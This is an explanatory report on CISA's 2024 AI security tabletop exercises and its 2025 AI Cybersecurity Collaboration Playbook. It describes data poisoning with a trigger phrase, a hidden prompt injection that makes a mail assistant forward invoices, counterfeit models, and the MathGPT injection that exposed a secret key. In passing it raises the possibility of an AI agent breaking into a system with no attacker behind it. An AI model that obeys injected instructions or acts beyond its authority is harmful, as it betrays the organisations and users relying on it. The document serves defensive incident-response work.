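# Government tabletop exercises for AI security incidents and the playbooks they produced

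## Incident response, tabletop exercises and why AI systems were thought to need their own

In a government tabletop exercise for AI security incidents, officials and companies talk through a fictional cyberattack on an AI system and say what they would do at each stage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure such as power and water, ran the federal government's first such exercise with private companies in June 2024 and a second later that year. In January 2025 it published a playbook that drew on both exercises and set out who does what, and who tells whom, when someone attacks an AI system. The exercises and the playbook build on incident response, the older discipline of preparing for security incidents, detecting and containing them, recovering, and reporting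 what happened.

### The incident-response cycle

The standard American guide to incident response is SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. The current revision, r3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An event counts as an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. It also counts if it breaks, or is about to break, the law or the organisation's own security policies.

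Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. Availability means that authorized users can use the system or data when they need to. The examples that Nelson and colleagues list fit fairly easily into these categories. A flood of connection requests that knocks a service offline is an attack on availability. Criminals who copy a company's files and then lock the company out of them breach both confidentiality and availability. Software that an attacker has altered before it reaches the vendor's customers has lost its integrity.

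Until 2025 NIST described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That description was still current when CISA ran its AI exercises. Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department types her password into a fake login page. If the company has prepared, it already has a list of its accounts, a record of normal logins, and a rule about who may lock a colleague out. Detection begins when monitoring software flags a login to her account from a country where the company has no staff, and an analyst calls her to ask whether it was hers. She says it was not, so the analyst contains the damage by locking the account and ending every open session. To eradicate the intrusion, the team resets the password, deletes the mail-forwarding rule that the intruder set up, and checks whether he reached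 other accounts from hers. Recovery means giving her a clean account and reversing any fraudulent payments. Someone also has to tell the bank, the company's lawyers and perhaps a regulator. In the post-incident phase, the team asks how the email with the fake link got past the mail filter, and changes the filter.

The 2025 revision replaced the circle with six functions from NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation; Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons feed back into all six at any time. Nelson and colleagues explain the change by noting that when NIST issued the previous edition in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before applying a lesson.

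Incident response also involves more people than it used to. Executives may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service. Lawyers, press officers and human resources staff are involved, as are outside firms such as cloud providers, which can sometimes spot an attack before the victim does because they see the traffic of many customers. Nelson and colleagues therefore want organisations to decide in advance which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down a system. They concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation and suggest covering the most common kinds of incident. Many organisations put these procedures into playbooks, which list the steps people should take in a given scenario.

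### How a tabletop exercise works

A playbook that nobody has tested may list a manager who left last year, and a tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find such errors. The planner's handbook in CISA's Tabletop Exercise Package (2023) defines a tabletop exercise as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario and advises organisations to begin planning at least three months ahead. The planners, who do not play, first agree on objectives, because the scenario and questions must support them. For example, one objective in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* was to examine how companies respond to "a multistage AI incident".

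A facilitator sets the scene and then releases the story in instalments, which exercise planners call injects. In the password case, an early inject might be an odd login, and a later one might be a call from the bank about a transfer that nobody remembers approving. After each inject, the facilitator asks the players questions such as who can lock the account on a Friday evening, who tells the customers, and when someone should call the police. The players answer in their real job roles, and ideally have the authority to speak for their organisations. CISA allows four hours, with roughly an hour each for the threat, the incident and its aftermath, and recovery. A single group works best with 25 to 30 players, but a larger gathering can split into tables and report back.

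Evaluators take notes throughout on whether the players' answers match the written plans. The session closes with a "hot wash", a short discussion in which the players judge their own performance. Over the next three to four weeks, the organisers draft an after-action report on strengths and weaknesses and an improvement plan that gives each correction an owner and a deadline. They can use these findings to write a playbook. For example, if every company assumed that another would warn the customers, the organisers can add a step that assigns the job. They can then test the draft with a second group of players, as CISA did with its AI playbook.

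FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, classes tabletops as discussion-based exercises, along with seminars and workshops, and drills as operations-based ones. In a drill, people perform the task itself, such as a fire department practising decontamination, an example given by NACCHO, the national association of county and city health officials. Functional exercises are also operations-based and are a step up from drills. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* page, managers work in real time during these exercises, but organisers usually only simulate the movement of staff and equipment. Tabletop players don't touch any systems or have to hurry, which makes it easy to get competitors and officials into one room but limits what anyone can learn there. They may discover a missing phone number or a disagreement about who is in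 charge, but not whether the monitoring software would have caught the login or whether the analyst would have locked the account in time.

### CISA, its partnership with industry, and the rules for sharing

Companies own most of the networks and AI systems that CISA worries about, so its exercises depend on companies taking part. CISA works with them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), whose formation it announced in August 2021, according to its fact sheet *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative*. The JCDC's legal basis is *Joint cyber planning office*, a section of the U.S. Code that Congress enacted on 1 January 2021 and that does not mention the JCDC by name. The section created an office inside CISA to write plans for cyber defence, develop them with private companies as far as practicable, and exercise them by modelling scenarios. It requires federal bodies including the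 National Security Agency, the FBI and US Cyber Command to take part, but it provides only for collaboration and consultation with companies and does not oblige them to join.

CISA describes JCDC as voluntary and keeps it separate from federal contracting, so membership does not affect a company's bids. It expects members to share information as well as receive it, and to send people who do operational work such as threat analysis rather than debate policy. More than 100 foreign cyber defence organisations also exchange information with JCDC. Most joint efforts involve no more than 20 organisations, because trust is easier to keep in a small group. Romans wrote in the CISA post *Extending the Breadth and Depth of our Partnerships* that JCDC "is not a specific team or organization" and used the name for the whole group of government and industry partners. CISA calls JCDC.AI, the part concerned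 with AI, a planning effort to build a working community of AI providers, AI security vendors and operators of critical infrastructure.

A company that reports a breach risks driving away customers or giving ideas to other attackers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects firms that share certain threat data with CISA if they meet the law's conditions. To handle shared information day to day, JCDC members use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* standard has four labels and one stricter variant.

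| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, such as the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Members of the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

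The source of the information picks the label, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely must ask the source first. In the password case, a firm might mark the fake page's address GREEN so that others can block it, and keep the clerk's name RED. CISA notes that TLP is not legally binding, but requires all JCDC participants, public and private, to observe strict limits on sharing information.

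### Three attacks on AI and the trouble with tracing them

By 2023 CISA had begun to treat AI systems as targets in their own right. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, CISA (2023) used the term adversarial machine learning for attacks that make a machine-learning system behave in ways its owner did not intend. It also warned that attackers look for weaknesses throughout the AI supply chain. Data poisoning, prompt injection and supply-chain tampering are three such attacks, and each leaves an investigator with less evidence than a stolen password does.

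Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. An attacker might slip several thousand messages containing an odd phrase into a spam filter's training data, all labelled "harmless". The finished filter then lets through any message with that phrase but handles everything else correctly, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the problem. The attack may be months old before anyone notices it. The fault is spread across a very large number of numerical settings rather than contained in a line of code, and engineers cannot easily trace it back to the false examples. A poisoned model also has no equivalent of a password reset. Its owner has to find the bad data and retrain, or go back to an earlier version and hope that it was clean.

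A language model takes in its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and no dependable mechanism separates the two. An attacker can therefore carry out a prompt injection without access to the training data, by putting instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. For example, an assistant that sorts a company's post might come across a line, in white text on a white background, ordering it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If it complied, it would send them from its own legitimate account. Investigators would find only an authorised system sending an email, with no malicious program or stolen credentials. If the company did not keep the text that the model had read, the evidence of what caused the email is lost. Even if it did, running the same text again may not reproduce the behaviour, because a model's output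 is partly random.

Supply-chain attacks are familiar from ordinary software, where an intruder alters a product at the vendor and every customer installs the altered version. AI systems have more components that can be tampered with. Most organisations download models that others trained, along with datasets and software libraries, and some model file formats can carry code that runs when a user opens the file. The victim may not know which version it is running, and the evidence of tampering is held by a supplier who may not have noticed anything. CISA's roadmap included a modest step, which was to check whether the tools for producing software bills of materials (lists of a program's components) also cover AI software.

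The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes the problem more generally. The institute argues that responders struggle to identify a root cause because models, data and outside services depend on one another, a model's workings are opaque, and its faults are hard to reproduce. If responders cannot tell which part is at fault, they may shut down the whole system and cause more disruption than the incident did. Many deployed models stay fixed between releases, so the institute's further claim that AI updates itself during operation is too broad, but the documents these models read and the tools they call do change from day to day.

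None of this proves that AI needs a separate kind of incident response, and CISA did not think so in 2023. Its roadmap treated AI as software to which "fundamental security practices still apply". The Japanese institute also proposes keeping the existing framework and extending it. There is still a narrower case for dedicated exercises, because the facts needed to explain an AI incident are likely to be spread across several parties, such as the developer of the model, the cloud company that hosts it and the hospital or utility that uses it. An investigator at any one of them will probably need help from the others.

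### The plan by early 2024

CISA published its AI roadmap in November 2023, weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on safe and secure AI. The roadmap had five lines of effort: using AI responsibly within the agency, helping others secure AI systems, protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, working with other agencies and governments, and hiring people who understood AI. JCDC.AI and the tabletop exercises were both part of the infrastructure work. Elsewhere in the roadmap, CISA committed to setting up incident response for its own use of AI and to running an AI vulnerability through the process researchers use to report software flaws to vendors.

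CISA described the exercises loosely. It wrote of tabletops "focused on AI-enhanced attacks", which would ordinarily mean attacks that use AI as a tool, but it wanted them to help protect AI systems from manipulation or abuse. It proposed to measure progress by counting publications and engagements, and admitted that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find. The roadmap also divided AI security into the use of AI by defenders, the security of AI systems, and the use of AI by adversaries, and none of these categories covers an AI system that breaks into something with no attacker behind it.

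On 12 February 2024 CISA followed with *Priorities of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative for 2024* (2024). Five of the six priorities covered state-backed hackers (especially Chinese ones), preparation for major incidents, election security, ransomware, and software that is secure by design. The sixth, in CISA's *2024 JCDC Priorities*, was to "decrease the risk posed by Artificial Intelligence (AI) to critical infrastructure", in coordination with the roadmap. CISA did not specify a date or a number of exercises for it.

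## The two exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024, four months after publishing those priorities, CISA held the first exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, gave the opening remarks, and Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division gave the closing remarks.

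CISA named 13 companies among the participants. Some, such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA, supply AI models or the computing power behind them. Four others (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence) specialised in selling products to secure AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* put the number of companies at 15 and reported that the national cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada attended as observers. CISA's list does not name Anthropic, Google or Meta, but it ends with "other leading technology firms", so one or two of them may have been there.

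None of the 13 is primarily a utility, a hospital or a bank. The first exercise was mostly for companies that build, host or protect AI, and CISA left organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure for the second. The first exercise also had about twice as many people as CISA recommends for a single group. If 50 people share four hours equally, each has less than five minutes to speak. That is enough time to find out who expects a call from whom, but not to work through any one company's response in detail.

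### The objectives and the scope

CISA set four objectives. It wanted to explore what information organisations could share about a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, and to examine companies' procedures in an incident with several stages. It also wanted to find weaknesses in industry and government response plans, and to assess what federal agencies, companies and foreign partners could offer each other and what they needed. Three of the four objectives mention information sharing, and none concerns the technical work of finding or repairing a compromised model.

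The players also needed a common vocabulary. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director at CISA, told CyberScoop that part of the task was "establishing the lexicon" with companies new to the field. He said an AI incident might endanger the AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. Participants' public remarks suggest he was right to worry about this. Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence described AI applications as targets, whereas Troy Bettencourt of IBM wanted to protect organisations from "AI-based attacks", in which AI is the attacker's tool. CISA's own roadmap had blurred the distinction between AI as a target and AI as a tool.

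CISA limited the exercise to incidents that "actually or imminently jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system, of any other system that the AI system had enabled or created, or of information stored on any of these. The incident also had to be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and to require intervention. Friedman (2024) quoted the start of this definition the next day in *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*, and SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* printed it in full.

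The opening words follow NIST's general definition of an incident, and the reference to other systems is an addition for AI. For example, if an attacker tampers with a coding assistant that then writes part of a billing program, the billing program falls within the scope even though nobody attacked it directly. The final condition narrows the scope. Stealing a copy of a company's model file without altering the original is a serious breach of confidentiality, but it does not meet the condition because the model behaves as before. A poisoned model whose trigger nobody has used yet is a borderline case. CISA probably restricted the scope this way because players with only four hours need an incident that forces them to act.

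The sentence omits NIST's phrase "without lawful authority", which reappears in the playbook's final definition, so the June wording, taken literally, would have covered an AI system that malfunctioned without an attacker. There is little sign that CISA intended this, because attackers cause every problem in the scenario it wrote.

### The scenario from Day 1 to Day 64

The scenario covers nine fictional weeks in three modules. The scenario document lists the injects for each module, the discussion questions, and the planners' desired outcomes, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from the organisation through which American water utilities share security information. CyberScoop reported that the planners wanted the players to work out what makes something an AI incident, what information they would need to share, and how companies and government could best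 work together.

The scenario begins with a phishing alert, the kind of trick that fooled the clerk with a fake login page. Security teams routinely respond by looking for other copies of the message, blocking the sender and asking whether anyone clicked. Nothing yet suggests that AI is involved, so the players first have to consider what would make them suspect it and whom they would then call.

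The AI system in the story is a fictional mail filter called "Spam-A-Less". Older filters relied on lists of banned senders and words, so an administrator could look up the rule that had let a bad message through. An AI filter learns from labelled examples, so it has no such rule to look up. One missed message is also weak evidence of tampering, because every filter misses some. The filter's vendor can judge this better, since it can check whether the error rate has risen for other customers too. The team may therefore need outside help to find out whether it has an AI incident.

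The next complication is a fake "LightningChat" model. Anyone can open an account on the public repositories where developers download models, so an attacker can alter a popular model or add malicious code to its files, then upload it under a name that looks genuine. The copy may answer questions as well as the original, so a developer who tries it notices nothing wrong. One safeguard is to compare the file's fingerprint, a short string computed from its contents, with the one published by the model's original developer. This works only if that developer has published a fingerprint and somebody checks it.

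A fake model affects more than one company. The repository's operator can take the files down and may know who downloaded them. The genuine model's developer can warn its users, and a company that has installed the fake can see what the software did on its network. These organisations have to combine what they know to find out how far the damage extends. They also have to agree on when to warn the public, because a warning protects other developers but also lets the attacker learn that someone has found the files.

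The players then learn that an attacker poisoned the filter's training data so that any message containing a trigger phrase gets through. Once investigators discover the phrase, they have an unusually good indicator of compromise, a trace that shows an attacker has been at work. The most common indicators are internet addresses and file fingerprints, which an attacker can change in minutes. The phrase is harder to replace because the filter learned it during training, so the attacker would have to poison the data again and wait for the next round of training. Meanwhile, every other customer of the filter can search its stored mail for the phrase.

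Sharing the phrase is risky, however, because anyone who knows it can use it to get a message through until the vendor repairs the filter. Publishing it would let any criminal do this, but keeping it secret would prevent the vendor's other customers from checking their mail. The company could use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees the phrase. Marking it AMBER, for instance, would let recipients and their clients check their mail but keep the phrase off the internet. Players who had used these labels only for internet addresses would have to think again about which one to choose.

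The attackers also steal data and conceal the theft. Thieves often do this by sending data out slowly, in small encrypted pieces, through a service that the victim's staff already use. Until now the players have mainly faced a problem of integrity, because the model and training set were compromised. The theft is a breach of confidentiality, and lawyers will want to know when the company discovered it, because many data breach laws set a deadline for telling customers or regulators. By Day 64, a company that deletes its mail logs after 30 days has also lost those from the whole first month, including any that could show whether the original phishing message led to the theft.

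The players must also deal with the shutdown of Spam-A-Less. Switching the filter off stops it from letting in the attackers' messages, but also lets in the junk and ordinary phishing it was still catching. A company without a clean earlier version to restore could install a simpler filter or have people check suspicious mail by hand, which is slow. NIST's advice to decide in advance who may disconnect a system is useful but incomplete, because a vendor and its customers may disagree. If the vendor turns the filter off for everyone, customers the attackers never targeted lose their protection needlessly.

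CISA has the government players enter in Module 3 without having heard the first two modules, so they know only what the companies choose to tell them. In an ordinary tabletop, everyone hears every inject. The officials would then have known about the poisoned data before any company decided to tell them, and a discussion of whether to tell them would have been artificial. In CISA's format, the companies have to explain nine weeks of events to people who know nothing about them. If the companies leave out the trigger phrase, no agency can warn anyone about it. The officials may also ask for details that no company thought to record.

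This is the best idea in the design because it requires the players to share information, not just discuss sharing it. It still makes sharing look easier than it is. A company that discloses a fictional breach loses no customers, faces no lawsuit, and does not have to consult its lawyers first.

CISA describes Spam-A-Less as an "autonomous defense agent". The term AI agent usually means a system that uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human supervision. A filter that blocks or releases mail without human approval fits that description to a modest degree, but its autonomy plays almost no part in the plot. Attackers corrupt the filter, people shut it down, and any harm it does is the result of the attack. The players could have treated it like any other compromised software, and they did not have to plan for an agent that causes an incident without an attacker.

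On 18 June, five days after the exercise, WaterISAC told its members that CISA had published the document used in play, and encouraged them to use it in their own exercises. Some press coverage had given the impression that the scenario was secret. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), published on 17 June, stated that CISA had not disclosed the simulated incident and called this standard practice for tabletops. CyberScoop also reported that the agency had not released details of the three modules. Both outlets may have been right when their reporters spoke to CISA.

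### The second exercise

CISA ran the second exercise in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests models for AI developers. According to Scale AI, more than 90 experts took part, from the US government, the financial sector, technology firms and leading AI companies. This time the fictional incident took place in financial services.

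The purpose also changed. In June there was no playbook, and CISA used the players' discussion to help write one. By September it had a draft, which it tested with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were bringing AI into their daily work. These operators had been missing from the June list. A procedure written by AI developers could easily overlook how much a company that only uses an AI product depends on its supplier for information about an incident.

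Finance was a reasonable sector to start with because American banks have long shared threat data through their own industry body, and their regulators expect prompt reports of serious incidents. If banks found a draft confusing, everyone else probably would too. Even a draft that banks could use might be too much for a small water utility with one person running its computers.

Scale AI wrote little about the incident itself, but it distinguished the security of the model, which depends on training and testing, from the outer layers where a company connects the model to its existing technology. One such connection is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the text that the model reads. Scale AI argued that traditional cybersecurity can contribute most in these outer layers, through monitoring, detection and incident response. For example,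 a bank could log every document that its software gives to the model, even if it has no means of inspecting the model itself.

Easterly later credited the playbook to about 150 AI specialists who took part in the two exercises, according to CISA. The figure appears to combine the attendance of more than 50 people in June and more than 90 in September, which comes to a little over 140. CISA's *2024 Year in Review* gives the June attendance as more than 100, twice the number in the agency's press release. The total would then be above 190, so the lower June figure is more plausible.

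The number of different people may also have been smaller than 150, because adding the attendance at the two exercises would count twice anyone who went to both. On the day CISA published the playbook, Cisco listed three employees who had taken part in the exercises. One was Hyrum Anderson, whom CISA had quoted in June as chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence.

### What CISA kept back and what participants reported

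As of September 2025, CISA's page on the exercises offered only the first scenario. CISA has not published the second scenario or an after-action report on either exercise. The lack of a report matters more, because the scenario contains only the questions, not the players' answers. CISA does publish after-action reports for some exercises. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), its report on a larger cyber exercise, is dated September 2024, the same month as the San Francisco event, and is marked TLP:CLEAR.

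CISA may have written a similar report on the AI exercises for internal use. It had good reason to be careful about publishing one, because companies will admit to fewer mistakes if they expect to read about them later, but a public report could omit names. Without a public report, outsiders can't tell which steps in the draft confused participants in the September exercise, or whether CISA changed those steps before publication. The public evidence is mostly remarks by people who attended, many of them published in CISA's own press releases, where companies are unlikely to complain.

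Romans told Axios that the first exercise had helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company in an AI incident, and had helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. This is one of the more concrete results, and a useful one, since a responder without those contacts can lose hours at the start of an incident. Kyle Wilhoit, director of threat research at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, said the discussion had also helped identify possible new threats, but Axios did not report which ones.

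Omar Santos of Cisco, who took part in the June exercise, wrote that organisations need secure and timely ways to exchange information if they are to detect AI incidents early, and that companies and government have to trust each other before an incident begins. He also warned that attackers increasingly target the AI supply chain, including open-source models and software libraries, which fits the fake LightningChat model in the scenario. CISA and its partners already believed most of these lessons when they planned the exercise. Santos did not describe a plan failing or two players discovering that each was waiting for the other to act.

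Lucas was more critical in *Thoughts*. According to his NVIDIA staff profile, *Joseph Lucas*, he is an offensive security researcher, meaning that he attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and he once served at US Cyber Command. He supported JCDC.AI, thought CISA had run the exercise very well and wanted more exercises. But he considered "information sharing" too broad a description of the problem. He thought companies may already have enough channels and stay silent because the risks of sharing seem greater than the benefits. He suggested asking each organisation what information it lacks, since this would show what it could gain by taking part.

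He also pointed out that government and industry each contain many parties. The Department of Justice and the Department of Defense have different missions and legal powers, and a company may see them differently. A broad industry group can include a firm's customers, competitors and suppliers. In the scenario, the vendor of Spam-A-Less might willingly tell CISA about the trigger phrase but hesitate to share it with a rival filter vendor. Lucas therefore wanted much more specific rules than membership of one group could provide, covering who receives which information and which details to remove first.

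Lucas also doubted that an AI security incident is very different from an ordinary one. He saw AI as a technique that fields such as finance and healthcare would adopt, and expected their existing procedures to cope with new demands such as a faster pace. Participants who spoke to Axios disagreed and said that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack. The scenario partly supports both views. An experienced response team would be familiar with the phishing, the data theft and the decision to shut down a system. It might not know how to search for a trigger phrase, though, or whether the vendor still has a clean copy of the training data. The team could follow its usual steps, but it would need to ask new questions and call new people.

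Lucas put the most weight on detection, advising companies to assume that attackers will get in and to reduce the time they take to notice and contain them. A tabletop cannot test that time. The exercises were better suited to the other problem he raised, how companies should share what they find. He could imagine situations in which he would call any of the participating organisations, but he found it hard to define one sharing protocol that would suit all of them at once. CISA attempted to write one in the playbook it published about four months after the second exercise.

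## The playbook of January 2025

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, two weeks after the year-end date it had promised in June. The agency wrote the 33-page playbook with the FBI, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, 21 companies, and the national cyber agencies of Australia and Britain. It is for security staff, such as analysts who investigate alerts and responders who deal with confirmed intrusions, at organisations that develop, supply or use AI. Following it is voluntary, and it does not override existing legal duties.

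At the time of the first exercise, CISA was planning an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their response to incidents. The final title omits the word "incident", and CISA described the playbook in its announcement as guidance on sharing incident information voluntarily. Omar Santos of Cisco still used the old name in his statement for the announcement.

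The new title suits the contents better, because most of the playbook concerns what to tell CISA and other partners, how to send it, and what CISA may do next. It has little advice on how to contain or repair a compromised AI system. CISA recommends that JCDC partners build the playbook into their own incident-response processes, so it evidently expects them to have containment and recovery procedures already. Unlike a large bank, a small utility may not have these.

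### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

CISA defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that actually or imminently jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of any other system that the AI system enabled or created, or of information on any of these. Most of this repeats the scope sentence from the June exercise, but CISA added the phrase "without lawful authority" and dropped the condition that the incident must disrupt the system's behaviour and require someone to intervene. These changes affect whether several kinds of event count as incidents.

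| Event | June 2024 scope | January 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model file and leaves the original untouched | Outside | Inside |
| An attacker poisons a model, but nobody has used the trigger yet | Borderline | Inside |
| A model malfunctions badly with no attacker involved | Inside, if read literally | Outside |
| An attacker tampers with a coding assistant, which then writes faulty billing software | Inside | Inside |

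Dropping the test of disrupted behaviour was an improvement. The test suited a four-hour exercise, but in real life it would have excluded model theft, which is among the most serious losses an AI developer can suffer. It would also have discouraged companies from reporting a poisoned model before it caused harm.

The added phrase comes from federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), the section that defines the terms in CISA's governing statutes, uses "without lawful authority" twice in its definition of an incident, once for the information and once for the system that holds it. The same section lists the kinds of information that companies can share with legal protection, including the harm caused by an incident. A company that applies the playbook's definition therefore uses nearly the same words on which its protection depends, which is probably why CISA put the phrase back.

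The phrase can be difficult to apply because a responder must first know something about the cause of an event. If a mail filter starts letting junk through, an attacker may have poisoned it, or the vendor may have released a bad update. Only the poisoning counts as an incident, and the vendor could take weeks to find out which happened. CISA reduces this problem by accepting reports of suspicious activity that nobody has confirmed. The phrase is harder to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a system with no attacker behind it.

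### The two checklists

CISA provides one checklist for routine sharing and another for reporting an incident or a vulnerability. Routine sharing covers observed malicious activity, trends, assessments, and a partner's unreleased publications. For instance, a security firm about to publish a report on a new way to poison models could show it to CISA first, so that the agency and other partners have time to prepare before criminals read it.

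The incident checklist is much more detailed, with about 60 items in nine groups. CISA reprinted it in an 11-page fact sheet as a tear sheet that responders can use on its own.

| Part of the checklist | What the reporter fills in |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempted attack, scanning or a vulnerability; whether the information is first-hand; how confident the reporter is |
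| Detection | How the attacker got in, how someone noticed, indicators of compromise, dates and times |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Known flaws that attackers are exploiting, and flaws that worry the reporter even without evidence of exploitation |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | The model's name, version, task, architecture, source and developer; software libraries and interfaces; any agent, copilot or third-party platforms |
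| Affected users or victims | Their sector, location and estimated number; the information lost; the type and severity of harm; outside systems that the model could reach |
| Broader impacts | Movement to other systems, theft of data, effects on the business, its suppliers and critical infrastructure |
| Mitigations | Status, category and technique, such as a return to an earlier version of the model |
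| Attribution | The attacker's identity if known, techniques, tools, and attempts to remove evidence |
| Technical data | The adversarial prompt and the model's response, overlap with earlier attacks, traces in files |

CISA most wants to learn about the attacker, who is the subject of eleven items. Only three concern what the victim did to limit or repair the damage. Some of the technical items, such as odd changes to the Windows registry or files in the recycle bin, come from ordinary investigations of malicious software on office computers and would be irrelevant to a prompt injection. CISA also encourages people reporting incidents to describe the attacker's techniques using two public catalogues from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation: ATT&CK, for attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS, for attacks on AI.

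The AI items are the useful addition, because an experienced responder would record internet addresses and timestamps without a reminder but might not think to record a model's version or who trained it. If two companies report the same strange behaviour a week apart, CISA can use these details to see that both installed the same model from the same source. Neither company could have discovered this alone. In the LightningChat scenario from the first exercise, comparing these details would have been the quickest way to find the fake.

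JCDC partners send the incident checklist by email, and organisations outside the partnership can also write to the JCDC. CISA also recommends its web form for reporting incidents because it sends reports through an encrypted channel. It asks partners who use the form to email a JCDC representative afterwards. CISA asks for little-known proofs of concept (working demonstrations of an attack) to be sent through a separate page for reporting vulnerabilities, because they are sensitive.

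These routes overlap awkwardly for AI. The incident checklist, which goes by email, includes adversarial prompts, but a new prompt that works is also a proof of concept. The same was true of the trigger phrase in the first exercise. A cautious responder would probably submit the prompt through the vulnerability page and email the rest of the checklist.

CISA urges partners to share "early and often" and welcomes incomplete reports. This is sensible, because few companies could fill in 60 items on the first day of an incident. But the reports may be hard to compare, for example if one company gives the model's version and another gives only the product's name.

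### MathGPT on the incident checklist

To show how the incident checklist works, CISA filled it in for a real attack on MathGPT, a small public website that answered math questions. According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), the site used OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic but better at writing programs, so MathGPT had it turn each question into Python code, then ran the code and displayed the answer.

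This design let visitors influence what program the site ran. In January 2023 someone tried several ways of making the model ignore its original instructions, and eventually got it to write code that did something other than mathematics. The code gave him access to the server's environment variables (settings a program reads when it starts) and to the secret key MathGPT used to pay for GPT-3. He also carried out a denial-of-service attack. AVID noted that he could have used up the site's query budget or brought the site down.

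The event easily fits CISA's definition. Exposing the key breached confidentiality, and the denial of service was an attack on availability. If someone had only copied the key, however, the event might have failed the June test, because the site would have kept answering questions as usual.

Several checklist items are easy to fill in for this case. The affected model is GPT-3, its task is turning questions into code, and its developer is OpenAI. Other people built the website, and Streamlit provided the platform. The attack came through the ordinary question box. The adversarial prompt is the most valuable item because others who run code written by a language model can test whether a similar prompt works on their own sites.

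The part of the checklist on attribution fits this case less well. CISA designed it for malicious actors, but the person behind this attack told the MathGPT and Streamlit teams what he had done and how. The teams learned of the problem from his report and had no need to compare his methods with those of known criminals.

CISA's completed example marks some fields as "unknown" and others as information the reporter is not willing to share. CISA may be able to help a company find out something it doesn't know, such as how many users an attack affected, and it can ask again later for information the company withheld, perhaps offering a stricter Traffic Light Protocol label. By including refusals in the example, CISA also made it easier for companies to send a partial report when their lawyers object to a complete one. Lucas, the NVIDIA researcher, had suspected that companies stay silent because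 sharing seems riskier than it is worth. The option to withhold a few answers lowers that risk, though it gives companies no new reason to share.

The completed example also omits the repairs, which according to AVID were filtering out certain prompts and replacing the stolen key. Other site owners would want to know this, and the information was already public. The checklist's design may partly explain the omission, because it divides mitigations into accepting, avoiding and transferring a risk. A prompt filter and a new key reduce a risk, which does not fit well into any of those categories.

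The example offers guidance on reporting, but responders would also have benefited from advice on containment, including whether these repairs were good enough. Replacing the key was essential, but a filter for particular prompts fails when someone finds a new wording. Running the model's code in an isolated environment, with no key to steal and a strict time limit, would be safer because a hostile program could do little harm there.

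### What CISA does with a report

CISA sorts each report by urgency, combines it with what other partners have sent, and checks whether it is accurate. Analysts then remove identifying details and add context from other sources. For example, they might find that an internet address in a bank's report also appeared in an attack on a hospital the month before. CISA uses the result to decide on defensive action, and it may share the information with companies, state and local governments, or foreign partners as far as the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows.

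The first exercise had rehearsed the beginning of this process, when government players knew only what the companies told them. The validation step matters more for AI than for most software because a model can behave oddly for harmless reasons. One report that a chatbot has started to recommend an unfamiliar website is weak evidence of tampering, but five about the same version of the model are much stronger evidence. CISA is better placed than any single company to collect these reports.

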